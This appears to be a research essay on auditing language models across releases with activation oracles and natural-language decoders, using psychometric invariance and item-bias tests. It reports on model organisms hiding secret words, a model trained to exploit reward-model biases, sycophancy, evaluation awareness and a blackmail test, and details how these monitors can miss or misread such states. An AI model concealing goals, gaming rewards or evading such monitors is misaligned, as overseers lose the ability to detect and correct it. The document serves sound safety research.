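The old decoder shows suspicion falling by 9 points, and the new one shows it rising by 9. Only the comparison between the two matched pairs, 24% and 24%, correctly shows no change. Matched pairs are not always more accurate, however. Among the Taboo oracles, the old one found the secret in the fine-tuned copies 94% of the time and the matched one 35%, so an auditor using the matched pair would have missed most of what fine-tuning had added. The four readings can reveal that the decoders disagree, but the auditor needs other evidence to decide which to believe.

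The two decoders can agree and both be wrong. In the notation $w = D(E(s, c))$, the design lets the auditor combine either decoder $D$ with either model, but not the old model's encoding $E$ with the new model's state $s$, because a model's encoding and state both come from its weights. If the new release encodes the same level of suspicion more strongly, both decoders may report a rise that didn't happen. To separate state from encoding, the auditor needs scenarios in which the level of suspicion is known to be the same in both releases, which would serve as the anchor items.

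Small differences between the decoders may also be due to chance in training. Blasi Núñez and colleagues averaged some of their results over seven fine-tuned copies and two training runs, and they note that the average could rise by about 7 percentage points if one copy's secret became readable in one of the runs. That is as large as the decoder differences in the first table. An auditor could estimate this noise by retraining the old decoder on the same model and data with a different random seed and measuring how much its readings change. Once both decoders exist, the rest of the design takes fairly little compute. The auditor doesn't need to keep the old model running, because any later decoder can read its saved activations on the 200 scenarios.

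## Changing the layer, the injection recipe or the answer format

A decoder's settings can change while the target model stays the same. Between two releases, a developer might find that the decoder works better on a later layer, at a higher injection strength, or with yes/no questions instead of free text. Any of these changes could move the suspicion figure from 10% to 25% even on the old release. Their effects are easy to study because researchers can keep the same target model and vary one setting at a time.

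### Reading another layer

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four activation oracles on the Taboo game with 20 secret words. Each oracle was trained on activations from the usual three depths (25%, 50% and 75%). The researchers then gave it activations from every layer in turn, with 100 samples per layer, and counted how often its free-text answer named the secret word.

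| Target model | Depth used in the main tests | Depths where the word was readable | Accuracy at the best trained depth | Accuracy at the best layer of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 25–89% | 47% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 75% | 58–91% | 35% | 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25% | 24–50% | 28% | 33% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 75% | 50–95% | 53% | 56% |

No single depth suits all four models. On Qwen3.6-27B, the reported accuracy was 6% at half depth, about chance, and 41% at three-quarters depth. An auditor who kept using half depth when moving from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.6-27B might conclude that the newer model had no secret. The oracle had trained on both depths, so unfamiliar input probably doesn't explain the gap.

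The 41% is less certain than the contrast. For the same layer, the sweep gives 35% and the full test of 6,000 samples gives 23%. The paper doesn't reconcile the three figures. The sweep used five prompts to the target model and the full test used 100, so the choice of prompts may partly explain the difference.

Bauer and colleagues trained separate oracles for different layers of Qwen3-8B, so each oracle read the layer it was trained on. They scored the oracles on AObench, their own set of oracle tests, which covers tasks such as detecting sycophancy and also measures vagueness and invented details. The best single layer was 22, at 62% of the depth. It scored 0.025 higher than layer 18, on a scale where the original recipe scores 0.244 after adjusting for guessing. Giving the oracle five neighbouring layers raised the score by 0.05. In a workshop abstract, though, Bauer and colleagues describe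 their results on multi-layer oracles as negative, because training loss fell but later tests showed no substantial gain. The benefit is probably small or depends on the task. *Reading Between the Layers* gives an example in which an oracle with three layers identified the language of a prompt and one with a single layer did not.

A higher score at a later layer could mean that the layer holds a clearer version of the same state, or that it holds something else, such as the answer the model is about to give. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores on different tasks don't rise and fall together across layers, as they should if depth only made the signal clearer or fainter. Their oracles classified texts about equally well from 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth, and from two depths the oracles hadn't been trained on. But moving from 50% to 75% lowered their scores on all three tests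 with hidden information.

Bazzani and Mossing found something similar with an NLA trained only on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. For six Taboo models, the NLA revealed the secret word more reliably when given an activation from an early layer. When they injected a concept at layer 12, the NLA also described it more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. The layer a decoder was trained on is therefore not always the best one for reading a given state.

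The clearest evidence that layers can hold different states comes from the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. It had learned to exploit the biases of reward models (models that score answers during training), for example by adding chocolate to recipes. NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way up did not, though they often mentioned the specific biases. An auditor who counted mentions of reward models would therefore find the motive only at the earlier layer. Perhaps the earlier layer represents why the model acts and the later one represents what it is about to do, but two layers of one model are too few to establish that.

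A model's suspicion that it is being tested could also be split across layers. An earlier layer might represent "this looks like a benchmark", while a later one might represent "answer carefully". If a new release strengthened only the later representation, decoders reading the two layers would give different results on whether suspicion had risen, and both could be accurate for their own layer.

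Layer labels can be misleading. Karvonen and colleagues count from zero, so their "layer 1" is the second layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem when comparing decoders on Qwen3.6-27B by giving them the same activation, taken at the input to block 45. Torrielli and colleagues found that software can also change the activations. With a newer implementation of attention, Qwen3.6-27B's activations had a cosine similarity of only 0.87 to 0.97 with the usual ones. The model still generated the same tokens, so an auditor who checked only its output would have missed the change.

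### What the injection formula keeps

AOs and NLAs insert activations in different ways. Let $v$ be the target model's activation and $h$ the decoder's own activation at the placeholder token. An AO computes

$$h' = h + s\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $s$ is the injection strength, normally 1. An NLA discards the placeholder's embedding (the list of numbers with which a token enters the first layer) and uses

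$$h' = \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant for that decoder.

Suppose, for example, that activations have only two numbers and the second encodes suspicion. The target's activation is (9, 12), which has length 15. The decoder's own activation is (4, −3), which has length 5, and $\alpha$ is 20.

| Target's activation | AO, $s=1$ | AO, $s=2$ | NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 12) | (7, 1) | (10, 5) | (12, 16) |
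| (18, 24), twice as long | (7, 1) | (10, 5) | (12, 16) |
| (16, 12), other property stronger | (8, 0) | (12, 3) | (16, 12) |

The AO keeps the placeholder's content, so its result points 45° away from the target's activation at strength 1 and 27° away at strength 2. The NLA's result points in the same direction as the target's activation. Both formulas discard the activation's length, as the second row shows. If a new release doubled the length of every activation, neither decoder could detect the change.

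The third row is more worrying for an auditor because the target's suspicion is still 12, but the NLA receives 12 instead of 16, and the AO at strength 1 receives 0 instead of 1. The suspicion appears weaker only because the model represents something else more strongly. This follows from the formulas, but nobody has measured the size of the effect in real decoders.

There are good reasons to standardise activation length anyway. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Gemma-3-27B occasionally produces activations far longer than usual. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the placeholder's activation, as Pan and colleagues had done. During training, the decoder's activations at those positions just before the injection grew 20-fold when the injection came after the first layer, and 100,000-fold when it came after the second. To solve this, they switched to adding a rescaled vector.

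The injection layer can also matter. On Llama-3.3-70B, injecting after the first layer instead of the second lowered scores on three tests by 1% to 11%. On the two smaller models, the researchers compared only training loss and found no significant difference.

### How strong the injection is

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a range of values for $\alpha$. At each value, they trained the verbalizer once on the correct summaries and once on randomised ones, and they chose the value with the largest gap in final loss. A large gap means that the verbalizer is getting useful information from the activation. The results suggested a rule of thumb of setting $\alpha$ near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer in question. They report that the verbalizer is meaningfully sensitive to $\alpha$, but they did not retune $\alpha$ during reinforcement learning.

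If a new release has activations with larger norms, the rule requires a larger $\alpha$. A developer could then claim to have left the recipe unchanged by keeping either the rule or the old $\alpha$.

For AOs, Bauer and colleagues found that raising the injection strength from 1 to 2 improved the overall AObench score only slightly, but raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. An oracle that invents less might also mention tests less often when the target model doesn't suspect one. If so, a developer who doubled the injection strength between releases would report a fall in suspicion even if the model hadn't changed.

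They also report that every Qwen3-8B run with NLA-style injection did significantly worse than runs with the AO formula, although they have no formal ablation. NLA-style injection changes the location, the use of replacement and the scale together, so we don't know which change caused the drop. They suspect the location, because activations at the very start of the network look unlike those in later layers.

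Torrielli and colleagues took oracles trained at injection strength 1 and, without retraining them, asked each question at five strengths from 0.5 to 1.5. The most common of the five answers was correct about as often as the ordinary answer. On three of the four oracles, answers that stayed the same across strengths were more likely to be correct (AUROC 0.68 to 0.76), but on Gemma-2-9B there was no relationship. Changing the strength may therefore have little effect on average accuracy and mostly affect the uncertain cases, which would include an auditor's borderline transcripts.

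Not every decoder is this sensitive. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into separate concepts. Its scores varied only modestly with the prompt's wording, the tokens that received the injection, and whether the vector was added or blended in. However, a single feature is probably easier to read than a whole activation, and the average score can stay steady even when scores for particular features change.

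### Which tokens the decoder receives

The best choice of tokens depends on what the auditor is looking for. Karvonen and colleagues got better results from the whole prompt than from a single token on every test except Taboo, where the single token that opens the assistant's turn worked noticeably better. Using that token raised Taboo accuracy from 4.4% to 21.6% for an oracle trained only on questions about hidden instructions.

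Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over windows of different widths before describing them. As the window widened, their NLAs revealed the secret word less often but became better at showing that Qwen3-8B's activations encoded that it had made something up, until the window extended beyond the invented passage. Averaging over a wide window dilutes a secret that is readable mainly at one token, but it makes a state that lasts for a whole passage easier to read. A developer who widened the window to save computing time could therefore report less concealment and more fabrication for the same model.

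Sampling a fixed number of tokens can also lower measured awareness if a new release writes longer responses. Suppose the model suspects a test during a passage of 100 tokens, and the auditor samples 50 tokens at random from the whole response. The chance of sampling at least one token from that passage is about 92% in a response of 2,000 tokens, but about 39% in a response of 10,000. Measured awareness would fall by more than half because the responses were longer.

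Something like this may already have happened within one model. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found less awareness with the NLA than the model expressed in its text. They attribute this to sampling only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. But the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statements of awareness didn't mention awareness either, so a larger sample might not have closed the gap.

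### Free text, fixed choices and confidence

After reading the activation, the decoder still has to express its answer in some format. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of getting an answer and a confidence score from an oracle:

- the probability of the answer word it writes;
- the share of 20 sampled answers that agree;
- a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes when asked how confident it is;
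- the probabilities it assigns to five labels, from "very low" to "very high";
- forced choice, which compares the probabilities of all 20 candidate words and picks the highest.

Each method used 6,000 samples per oracle (20 words, 100 prompts to the target and three questions to the oracle). The table compares free-text and forced-choice accuracy and gives the second method's calibration error, the average gap between the oracle's confidence and its accuracy. Temperature controls how much the 20 samples vary.

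| Target model | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, forced choice | Calibration error at temperature 1.0 | Lowest calibration error (temperature) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.414 | 0.646 | 0.057 | 0.057 (1.0) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.234 | 0.533 | 0.147 | 0.077 (2.0) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.217 | 0.590 | 0.177 | 0.040 (1.75) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.433 | 0.550 | 0.134 | 0.117 (1.3) |

Forced choice was more accurate than free text on every oracle, but the gain varied enough to change the ranking. In free text, Gemma-3-27B came first and Gemma-2-9B last, 22 points behind. In forced choice, Gemma-2-9B was 4 points ahead of Gemma-3-27B. Which of these two models appears to represent its secret more readably therefore depends on the answer format.

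The researchers attribute the gain to competition between possible answers. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, because the oracle wrote something like "secret" or "password", or nothing. In 32% to 48% of these cases, forced choice found the right word, so the information had reached the oracle but it had written a more generic word instead. A new decoder that is less likely to write "secret" would therefore name more secrets without reading activations any better. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* also reports some signal when its oracles chose among plausible reasons for backtracking instead of writing their own.

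Forced choice needs a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown motive doesn't have. It also returns one of the candidates even if the activation contains nothing relevant.

The oracle's confidence was a useful measure when the researchers read it from label probabilities, but not when they used the number it wrote. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and on Qwen3.6-27B its number was higher on average when it was wrong. When the researchers asked for one of five labels instead, the probability of "very high" distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.81.

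Agreement between samples worked better, but the same level of agreement doesn't imply the same accuracy for every decoder. At a temperature of 0.7, the calibration error was 0.10 on Qwen3-8B and 0.34 on Gemma-2-9B. An auditor who gives "80% of samples agree" the same weight on both would be much too confident about Gemma-2-9B. Five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a suitable temperature for each oracle. Known answers are much harder to get for whether a model suspects it is being tested.

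Forced choice had the highest AUROC and the written number had the lowest on all four oracles, and resampling the words and prompts almost never changed this. However, all four oracles used the same training recipe, so a decoder trained differently might not show the same pattern.

Training can also improve performance on one answer format while worsening it on another. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the learning rate for the Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle, scores on yes/no and open-ended questions sometimes moved in opposite directions. In a more extreme case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained decoders on two or three million examples of reproducing earlier text, then on answering questions. On one test, these decoders ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text instead.

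### A habit of answering "No"

A shifted threshold explains how the original oracle could have an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83 on Bauer and colleagues' sycophancy task. The oracle answers "yes" when $m$, its score for "yes" minus its score for "no", is above zero.

Suppose half the cases are sycophantic and half are honest, and that the margins in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging −3.00 for sycophantic cases and −4.35 for honest ones. These values are invented to match the reported results. A random sycophantic case then has an 83% chance of a higher margin than a random honest one. But nearly every margin is below zero, so the oracle answers "no" almost every time and gets half the cases right. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, it would get 75% right.

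If a retrained decoder gave margins 3 points higher in every case, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the share of "yes" answers would rise from almost zero to 29%. An auditor who relied on that share would report a large increase in sycophancy even though the model had not changed.

Bauer and colleagues recommend AUROC for yes/no tasks, partly because it depends much less than accuracy on how the question is phrased. AUROC is good for finding out whether an oracle has picked up any information, but it doesn't help with comparing rates between releases, because it ignores the threshold shifts that would distort them. Its lower sensitivity to phrasing also suggests that rewording a question mostly moves the threshold. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings moved their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. An auditor should save the margins as well as the answers,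 since a later shift is much easier to spot in the margins.

### When the grader changes

Free text needs a grader, usually another language model, which may change between releases too. Suppose the decoder's descriptions really mention awareness of a test in a share $p$ of cases. The grader catches a fraction $t$ of these and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the rest. The measured share is

$$\hat p = f + (t - f)\,p$$

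This has the same form as the linear model of a reading, with the false-alarm rate $f$ as the intercept and $t-f$ as the loading. Replacing the grader can change both.

Under the any-of-50 rule, the whole rise in the running example could come from a small change in the decoder's vocabulary or from a new grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.6% instead of 0.2%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' hand check of 186 descriptions is a reasonable way to find gross errors, but it is too small to distinguish these two rates. A sample of that size would contain on average 0.4 false alarms at the lower rate and 1.1 at the higher.

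In a different test, another model wrote reports on its audits. To grade them, the researchers started from an earlier team's instructions and added a clause that gives credit for evidence from inside the model. They graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the instructions until the grader agreed with them, and then froze the grader for all the runs. The added clause was sensible, but it means that success rates under the new instructions don't measure the same thing as success rates under the old ones.

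Even with a frozen grader, a change in the decoder's style can change the scores. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded their NLAs for claims that a judge model could verify. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, so they limited it to the last 50 steps. A frozen grader that counts "this is a safety test" might not count "possibly some kind of assessment", even if both describe the same activation.

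The grader is the easiest part of the instrument to check, because an auditor can save the old text descriptions and have the new grader score them again. Any difference between the old and new scores comes from the grader.

### What a correction would need

None of these studies ran an invariance test, but their findings suggest which level of invariance each change is most likely to violate. That level determines how an auditor could correct for the change.

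| Change | Level most at risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Another layer | Configural | The new layer may hold a different state |
| Other tokens or a wider window | Configural | States at one token and states across a passage respond differently |
| Written confidence instead of label probabilities | Metric | The written number hardly responds to whether the answer is right |
| Free text instead of forced choice | Metric | Generic words compete with the answer by different amounts in each decoder |
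| A stronger unrelated property, after length is standardised | Scalar | The reading falls although the state is the same |
| A shifted "yes" threshold or a reworded question | Scalar | All readings move together |
| Injection strength or sampling temperature | Strict | Uncertain answers become more or less stable |

These are judgments about the main risk, and a single change can threaten several levels. For example, a higher injection strength could also alter the loading.

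A constant shift in the margins is the easiest change to correct. If the auditor has cases where the state is known to be the same under both settings, the average difference between the readings gives the offset. If the loading changes too, the auditor needs cases at two or more known levels, because one level can't separate a change in slope from a change in offset. To measure a change in noise, the auditor needs repeated readings of the same cases. If the new layer holds a different state, rescaling can't make the readings comparable, so the auditor should keep reading the old layer alongside the new one and report them as separate measures.

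## Testing question by question

A 15-point rise in a decoder's average reading could come from a small shift in every question or a large shift in a few. Psychologists tell these apart by testing for differential item functioning (DIF). An item (here, a question) shows DIF if cases at the same level of the construct give different results on it in two groups. In this case, the groups are model versions or other conditions.

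The condition "at the same level" is essential because a real rise in suspicion isn't DIF. Testers therefore sort cases by their level of the construct before comparing the groups.

### Comparing matched cases

Holland and Thayer (1988), in *Differential Item Performance and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, adapted for this purpose a statistic that Mantel and Haenszel had published in 1959. Suppose an auditor asks a decoder 20 questions with known answers about 200 runs of each release. The auditor counts how many of the 20 the decoder gets right on each run, and uses this score to sort the runs into a low and a high stratum, each with 100 runs from each release. One of the questions gives these (invented) results:

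| Stratum | Old release, right / wrong | New release, right / wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 / 80 | 10 / 90 | 2.25 |
| High | 80 / 20 | 65 / 35 | 2.15 |

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure combines the strata into a common odds ratio:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

In stratum $k$, $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers on the old release, $C_k$ and $D_k$ are the same counts for the new release, and $N_k$ is the total number of answers. The low stratum adds 20 × 90/200 = 9 to the numerator and 80 × 10/200 = 4 to the denominator. The high stratum adds 14 and 6.5. The common odds ratio is 23/10.5 = 2.19, so on matched runs the odds of a right answer are about twice as high on the old release.

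The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American test developer, converts this ratio to its delta scale, which gives −2.35 × ln(2.19) = −1.84. The minus sign means the question has become harder for the new group. ETS puts a question in class C (moderate to large DIF) if the size of its delta is at least 1.5 and significantly larger than 1. Of the remaining questions, those with a delta at least 1 in size and significantly different from zero go in class B. All others go in class A (negligible DIF).

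A delta of 1.84 is big enough for class C, but with 400 answers its standard error is about 0.60. The estimate is therefore only 1.4 standard errors above 1, and the usual one-sided test requires 1.64. This puts the question in class B, although the same percentages from about 560 answers would put it in class C. Zwick (2012) found in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that the class C rule often has low detection rates even in large samples, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a class B item is harmless.

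Without the strata, the auditor could easily miss the change. The decoder answers this question correctly in 50% of the old release's runs. If the new release had 300 runs in the high stratum and 100 in the low one, and its percentage in each stratum stayed the same, its overall figure would be 51%, even though the question had become harder in both strata.

A score is only a stand-in for the construct. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning* (Zwick, 1989) explains Holland and Thayer's proof that this stand-in works under the Rasch model. In that model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the level of the construct minus the difficulty of the item, so all items have the same loading. If an item then follows the same curve in both groups, its true common odds ratio is 1. Decoder questions probably differ in their loadings,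 so the proof doesn't cover them. Two strata are also very coarse, and a real analysis would use many more.

### Shifts that change direction

The example shows uniform DIF, because the new release is at about the same disadvantage at both levels. In non-uniform DIF, the size or direction of the difference depends on the level of the construct.

Suppose the new release instead gets 35 right in the low stratum and 65 in the high one. The question has become easier for low-scoring runs and harder for high-scoring ones. These effects cancel, so the common odds ratio is 20.5/20.5 = 1.

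Rogers and Swaminathan (1993), in *A Comparison of Logistic Regression and Mantel-Haenszel Procedures*, note that the Mantel-Haenszel procedure isn't designed to find this kind of DIF. They compared it with logistic regression, a more general method that they had published in 1990:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\eta + \beta_2 g + \beta_3\,\eta g$$

Here $\eta$ is the level of the construct (0 for the low stratum, 1 for the high), and $g$ is the condition (0 for the old release, 1 for the new). The interaction $\beta_3$ measures any change in slope. If $\beta_2$ differs from zero and $\beta_3$ does not, the DIF is uniform. In the linear model, $\beta_2$ corresponds to a shifted intercept and $\beta_3$ to a changed loading.

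| New release, right answers (low / high stratum) | Common odds ratio | $\beta_2$ | $\beta_3$ (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 65 | 2.19 | −0.81 | 0.04 (0.53) |
| 35 / 65 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −1.53 (0.46) |

The pattern in the second row could realistically occur with decoders. A decoder that replaced half its answers with coin flips would produce these numbers, because random answers pull high and low success rates towards 50%. Any change that makes a decoder noisier could therefore cause non-uniform DIF that the Mantel-Haenszel procedure can't detect.

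Narayanan and Swaminathan (1996), in *Identification of items that show nonuniform DIF*, compared several methods under 384 conditions. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure wasn't very effective when the groups' curves crossed, though its false-alarm rate stayed within the expected limits. Logistic regression was better at finding non-uniform DIF, but it raised more false alarms than it should have. An auditor could use logistic regression as the main test and be cautious about a question that only just fails it.

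### Drift from one version to the next

Educational testers also reuse questions over many years, which is closer to an auditor's situation than a comparison of men and women. They call a change in an item's difficulty or loading over time item parameter drift. Bock, Muraki and Pfeiffenberger studied ten years of a College Board physics test in *Item Pool Maintenance in the Presence of Item Parameter Drift* (1988). The items' difficulties drifted steadily relative to one another, in directions that depended on their content and were in line with changes in what American schools emphasised. The researchers found no evidence of drift in how well the items separated strong from weak students.

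A language model's training data is a sort of curriculum. If the data for a new release includes more discussion of benchmarks but no more of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), questions about benchmarks may drift while those about red-teaming do not. This is an inference from the school case, but it suggests that an auditor should group questions by subject before looking for a pattern in the DIF.

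*A review of the effects on IRT item parameter estimates* (2010) lists other causes of drift, including an item's wording, its position in the test, and whether test-takers have seen it before (exposure). Exposure could also occur here if a developer publishes its 200 scenarios, since they may end up in the training data of the next release, which could then recognise them.

In that case the decoder might be detecting a real suspicion that applies only to the published scenarios. The tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias. A statistical test can find the scenarios that changed, but the auditor has to decide whether recognising a leaked scenario counts as part of the construct.

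Drift is most harmful in the anchor items, which are used to put the conditions on one scale. If one of five anchors drifts by a full unit, aligning the two releases by the anchors' average shifts the whole scale by 0.2 units, and every stable question appears to have drifted by 0.2 units in the opposite direction.

An item that has long served as an anchor can still drift. TIMSS, an international study of school mathematics and science, treats its repeated items as invariant over time. Park, Lee and Xing (2016), in *Investigating the Impact of Item Parameter Drift for Item Response Theory Models*, examined 21 of these items from 1999, 2003 and 2007. They found drift and signs of two hidden subgroups of students, although the standard model assumes that one set of item parameters fits everyone.

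The delta plot, a common check for drift, compares the percentage of right answers to each repeated item across years. Michaelides, in *A Mantel-Haenszel Procedure in Test Equating*, considers it crude because it reduces each item to one number, and instead uses the Mantel-Haenszel statistic on the repeated items. An auditor who compares only the average reading per question on two releases is doing essentially what the delta plot does.

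### Twenty secret words and four decoders

None of the decoder studies discussed here ran a DIF test, but Torrielli and colleagues published data that allow a rough one. They reported how often each of their four activation oracles named each of the 20 secret words in the Taboo game. Each oracle answered 300 times per word, and each answer was the most common of 20 samples. The table gives the results for eight of the words, in percent.

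| Secret word | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moon | 82.7 | 38.0 | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| jump | 62.7 | 24.0 | 63.3 | 55.3 |
| flag | 52.3 | 9.7 | 51.3 | 47.7 |
| snow | 72.7 | 41.3 | 32.0 | 48.7 |
| salt | 47.7 | 27.7 | 6.0 | 52.7 |
| gold | 32.7 | 24.7 | 4.7 | 30.0 |
| blue | 18.0 | 50.0 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| rock | 12.0 | 17.0 | 8.7 | 58.7 |
| Average of all 20 | 40.2 | 22.5 | 21.9 | 42.9 |

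The oracles for Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-2-9B (the middle two columns) look equally good overall, with averages less than one point apart. But their scores on individual words differ by an average of 18 points, where chance alone would give about 3. The Gemma oracle is 42 points ahead on "flag", and the Qwen oracle is 34 points ahead on "blue".

If equal totals meant equal levels of the construct, most of these words would show DIF. If the 300 answers per word are treated as independent, 18 of the 20 words differ significantly between the two oracles, after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. The answers aren't independent, though, because three questions go to each set of activations. If the second and third questions add no information, there are effectively only 100 answers per word, and 12 words still differ.

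Which oracle scores higher can therefore depend on which words are tested. In a side experiment on calibration, Torrielli and colleagues cut the list to as few as two words, "snow" and "ship". On those two, the Qwen3-8B oracle averages 65% and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle 26%, a lead of about 40 points, compared with 18 points on all 20 words. On "blue" and "rock", the Qwen3.6-27B oracle leads by 18 points.

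Every cell in the table comes from a different target model, so the differences may not all be due to the decoders. A copy of Gemma-2-9B fine-tuned to hide "flag" is a separate model organism from the copy that hides "salt". If the oracle reads "flag" more often than "salt", it may be better at that word, or fine-tuning may have put "flag" into the activations more strongly. In an ordinary DIF test, the same people answer every question, but here each item uses a different model.

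Torrielli and colleagues took the Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B copies from two earlier projects and trained the copies of the 27-billion-parameter models themselves. For those, they mixed the secret-word conversations one to one with ordinary chat and stopped training when a copy no longer improved on held-out examples. Two copies may therefore have had different amounts of training, which could easily affect how strongly they encode their secret words. The oracles also read their target models at different depths.

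The ranking of words doesn't point to a simple cause. The two Qwen oracles have a rank correlation of 0.38 and the two Gemma oracles 0.21, so being in the same model family explains little. The strongest agreement (0.65) is between Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which come from different families but are both small. Torrielli and colleagues used one recipe for all the copies of the two larger models, yet the correlation between those two models is only 0.34. With 20 words, these correlations are too imprecise to support a theory.

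A better experiment would train several copies for each word with different random seeds. If the Qwen3.6-27B oracle did badly on all the "flag" copies, the problem would be in how that oracle or model family handles the word. If its success varied widely among them, differences between the training runs would be the more likely explanation.

### Matching on the decoder's own score

In the first example, the auditor matched runs by the decoder's score. If the decoder has drifted, so has its score, and the matching can be badly wrong.

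Suppose ten questions measure suspicion. Between releases, eight of them rise by one logit (the log-odds unit of the logistic model) although suspicion stays the same. The average rises by 0.8. After matching on the total, the eight questions that drifted appear to be only 0.2 too high, which ETS would call negligible. The two stable questions appear to be 0.8 too low, well past the 0.64 that corresponds to a delta of 1.5. The auditor drops the two stable questions, finds that the remaining eight agree perfectly, and wrongly reports that suspicion has risen by one logit.

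This problem is well known in psychometrics. According to *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees*, the total score is a good basis for matching only if no items have differential item functioning (DIF) or if the effects cancel out across items, and both are unlikely. *Anchor Point Selection* describes a common method that first tests each item against all the others, then keeps the four that look most stable as anchors. The method produces far too many false alarms when most of the DIF favors the same group.

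The usual remedy is purification, in which the tester removes items suspected of DIF from the matching score and repeats the test, often several times. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* points out that this assumes a reasonably large set of items without DIF. In the ten-question example, only two questions are stable, and purification removes both.

Zwick's 2012 review found that purification helps when DIF goes mainly in one direction but can lower detection rates when DIF is balanced. It recommends purifying when the expected pattern is unknown. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, reject the common assumption that purification always improves accuracy. Newer methods also require judgment. *Anchor Detection Strategy in Moderated Non-Linear Factor Analysis for Differential Item Functioning* compares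 two methods on the same data. Both picked the first item as an anchor, but for another item each method found a significant effect that the other missed.

For the secret words, the choice of anchors can change which oracle comes out ahead, and the table doesn't show which anchors are right. Suppose an auditor treats "jump" and "smile" as equally readable in the Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-2-9B copies. The Qwen oracle does about 1.7 logits worse on both, so the auditor raises all its other results by that amount. Its lead on "snow" then grows from 0.4 logits to 2.1. If the auditor instead anchors on "salt" and "gold", where the Qwen oracle does about 1.8 logits better, the correction lowers its other results, and the Gemma oracle leads on "snow" by 1.4.

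Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave translated benchmarks to about 100 language models and looked for questions whose difficulty had changed relative to English. On MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems in 11 languages, they ranked the problems by difficulty in each language. They used the 63 with the most stable ranks as anchors for matching and tested the other 187. On average, 48.3% of the tested problems showed significant DIF. On Global MMLU, which covers general knowledge in seven languages, the figure was 31.8%.

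These rates are high, but the MGSM figure excludes the 63 anchors, the most stable quarter of the problems. If none of the anchors had DIF, about 36% of the whole set would show it. The average shift among tested items was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM.

The anchors let Dhar and colleagues avoid assuming that a model is equally able in both languages. They say in an appendix that matching on ability is ill-defined in their setting because the language itself affects how well a model performs. The anchors solve only part of this problem, because a question can become harder and still keep its rank if all the others become harder too. The method treats such a shared shift as a feature of the language. This is fine for finding bad translations, but an auditor mainly needs to know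 whether the shift comes from the model or the decoder.

They also found that the items' power to separate strong from weak models was much less consistent across languages than their difficulty. For MGSM, the average rank correlation between languages was about 0.10 for separating power and about 0.5 for difficulty. Estimation error explains some of the gap, but estimates from two halves of the model pool agreed much better within a language (0.61). Bock and colleagues saw no such instability over ten years of physics tests. It isn't clear which case a new decoder would resemble, so auditors should also test for non-uniform DIF.

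If only the decoder has changed, an auditor can avoid the matching problem by running both decoders on the same saved activations. To compare two releases of the target model, the auditor needs some evidence about the model's state that doesn't come from the decoder, such as the model's behaviour or written statements. Facts or states that researchers have planted in the model would be better evidence.

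### A procedure for decoders

The steps below adapt these methods to two releases. Nobody has tried the whole sequence on a decoder, so some details will probably need to change.

1. Fix the scenarios, questions, layer, injection recipe and grader before looking at any readings from the new release. Word half of the questions so that "yes" indicates suspicion, and half so that "no" does.
2. Sample each answer 10 to 20 times and record the share of "yes" answers. For Torrielli and colleagues, most of the gain in calibration came within the first 10 samples.
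3. Choose several anchors on outside evidence, and write down the reasons. *Using restricted factor analysis to select anchor items* notes that one is the minimum for a testable model, but with only one anchor nobody can notice that it has drifted.
4. Test each anchor against the others, remove any that stand out, and repeat. If this removes most of them, stop.
5. Match runs from the two releases by their score on the remaining anchors.
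6. For each other question, fit the logistic model with and without $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$, and test both terms together.
7. Correct for the number of tests.
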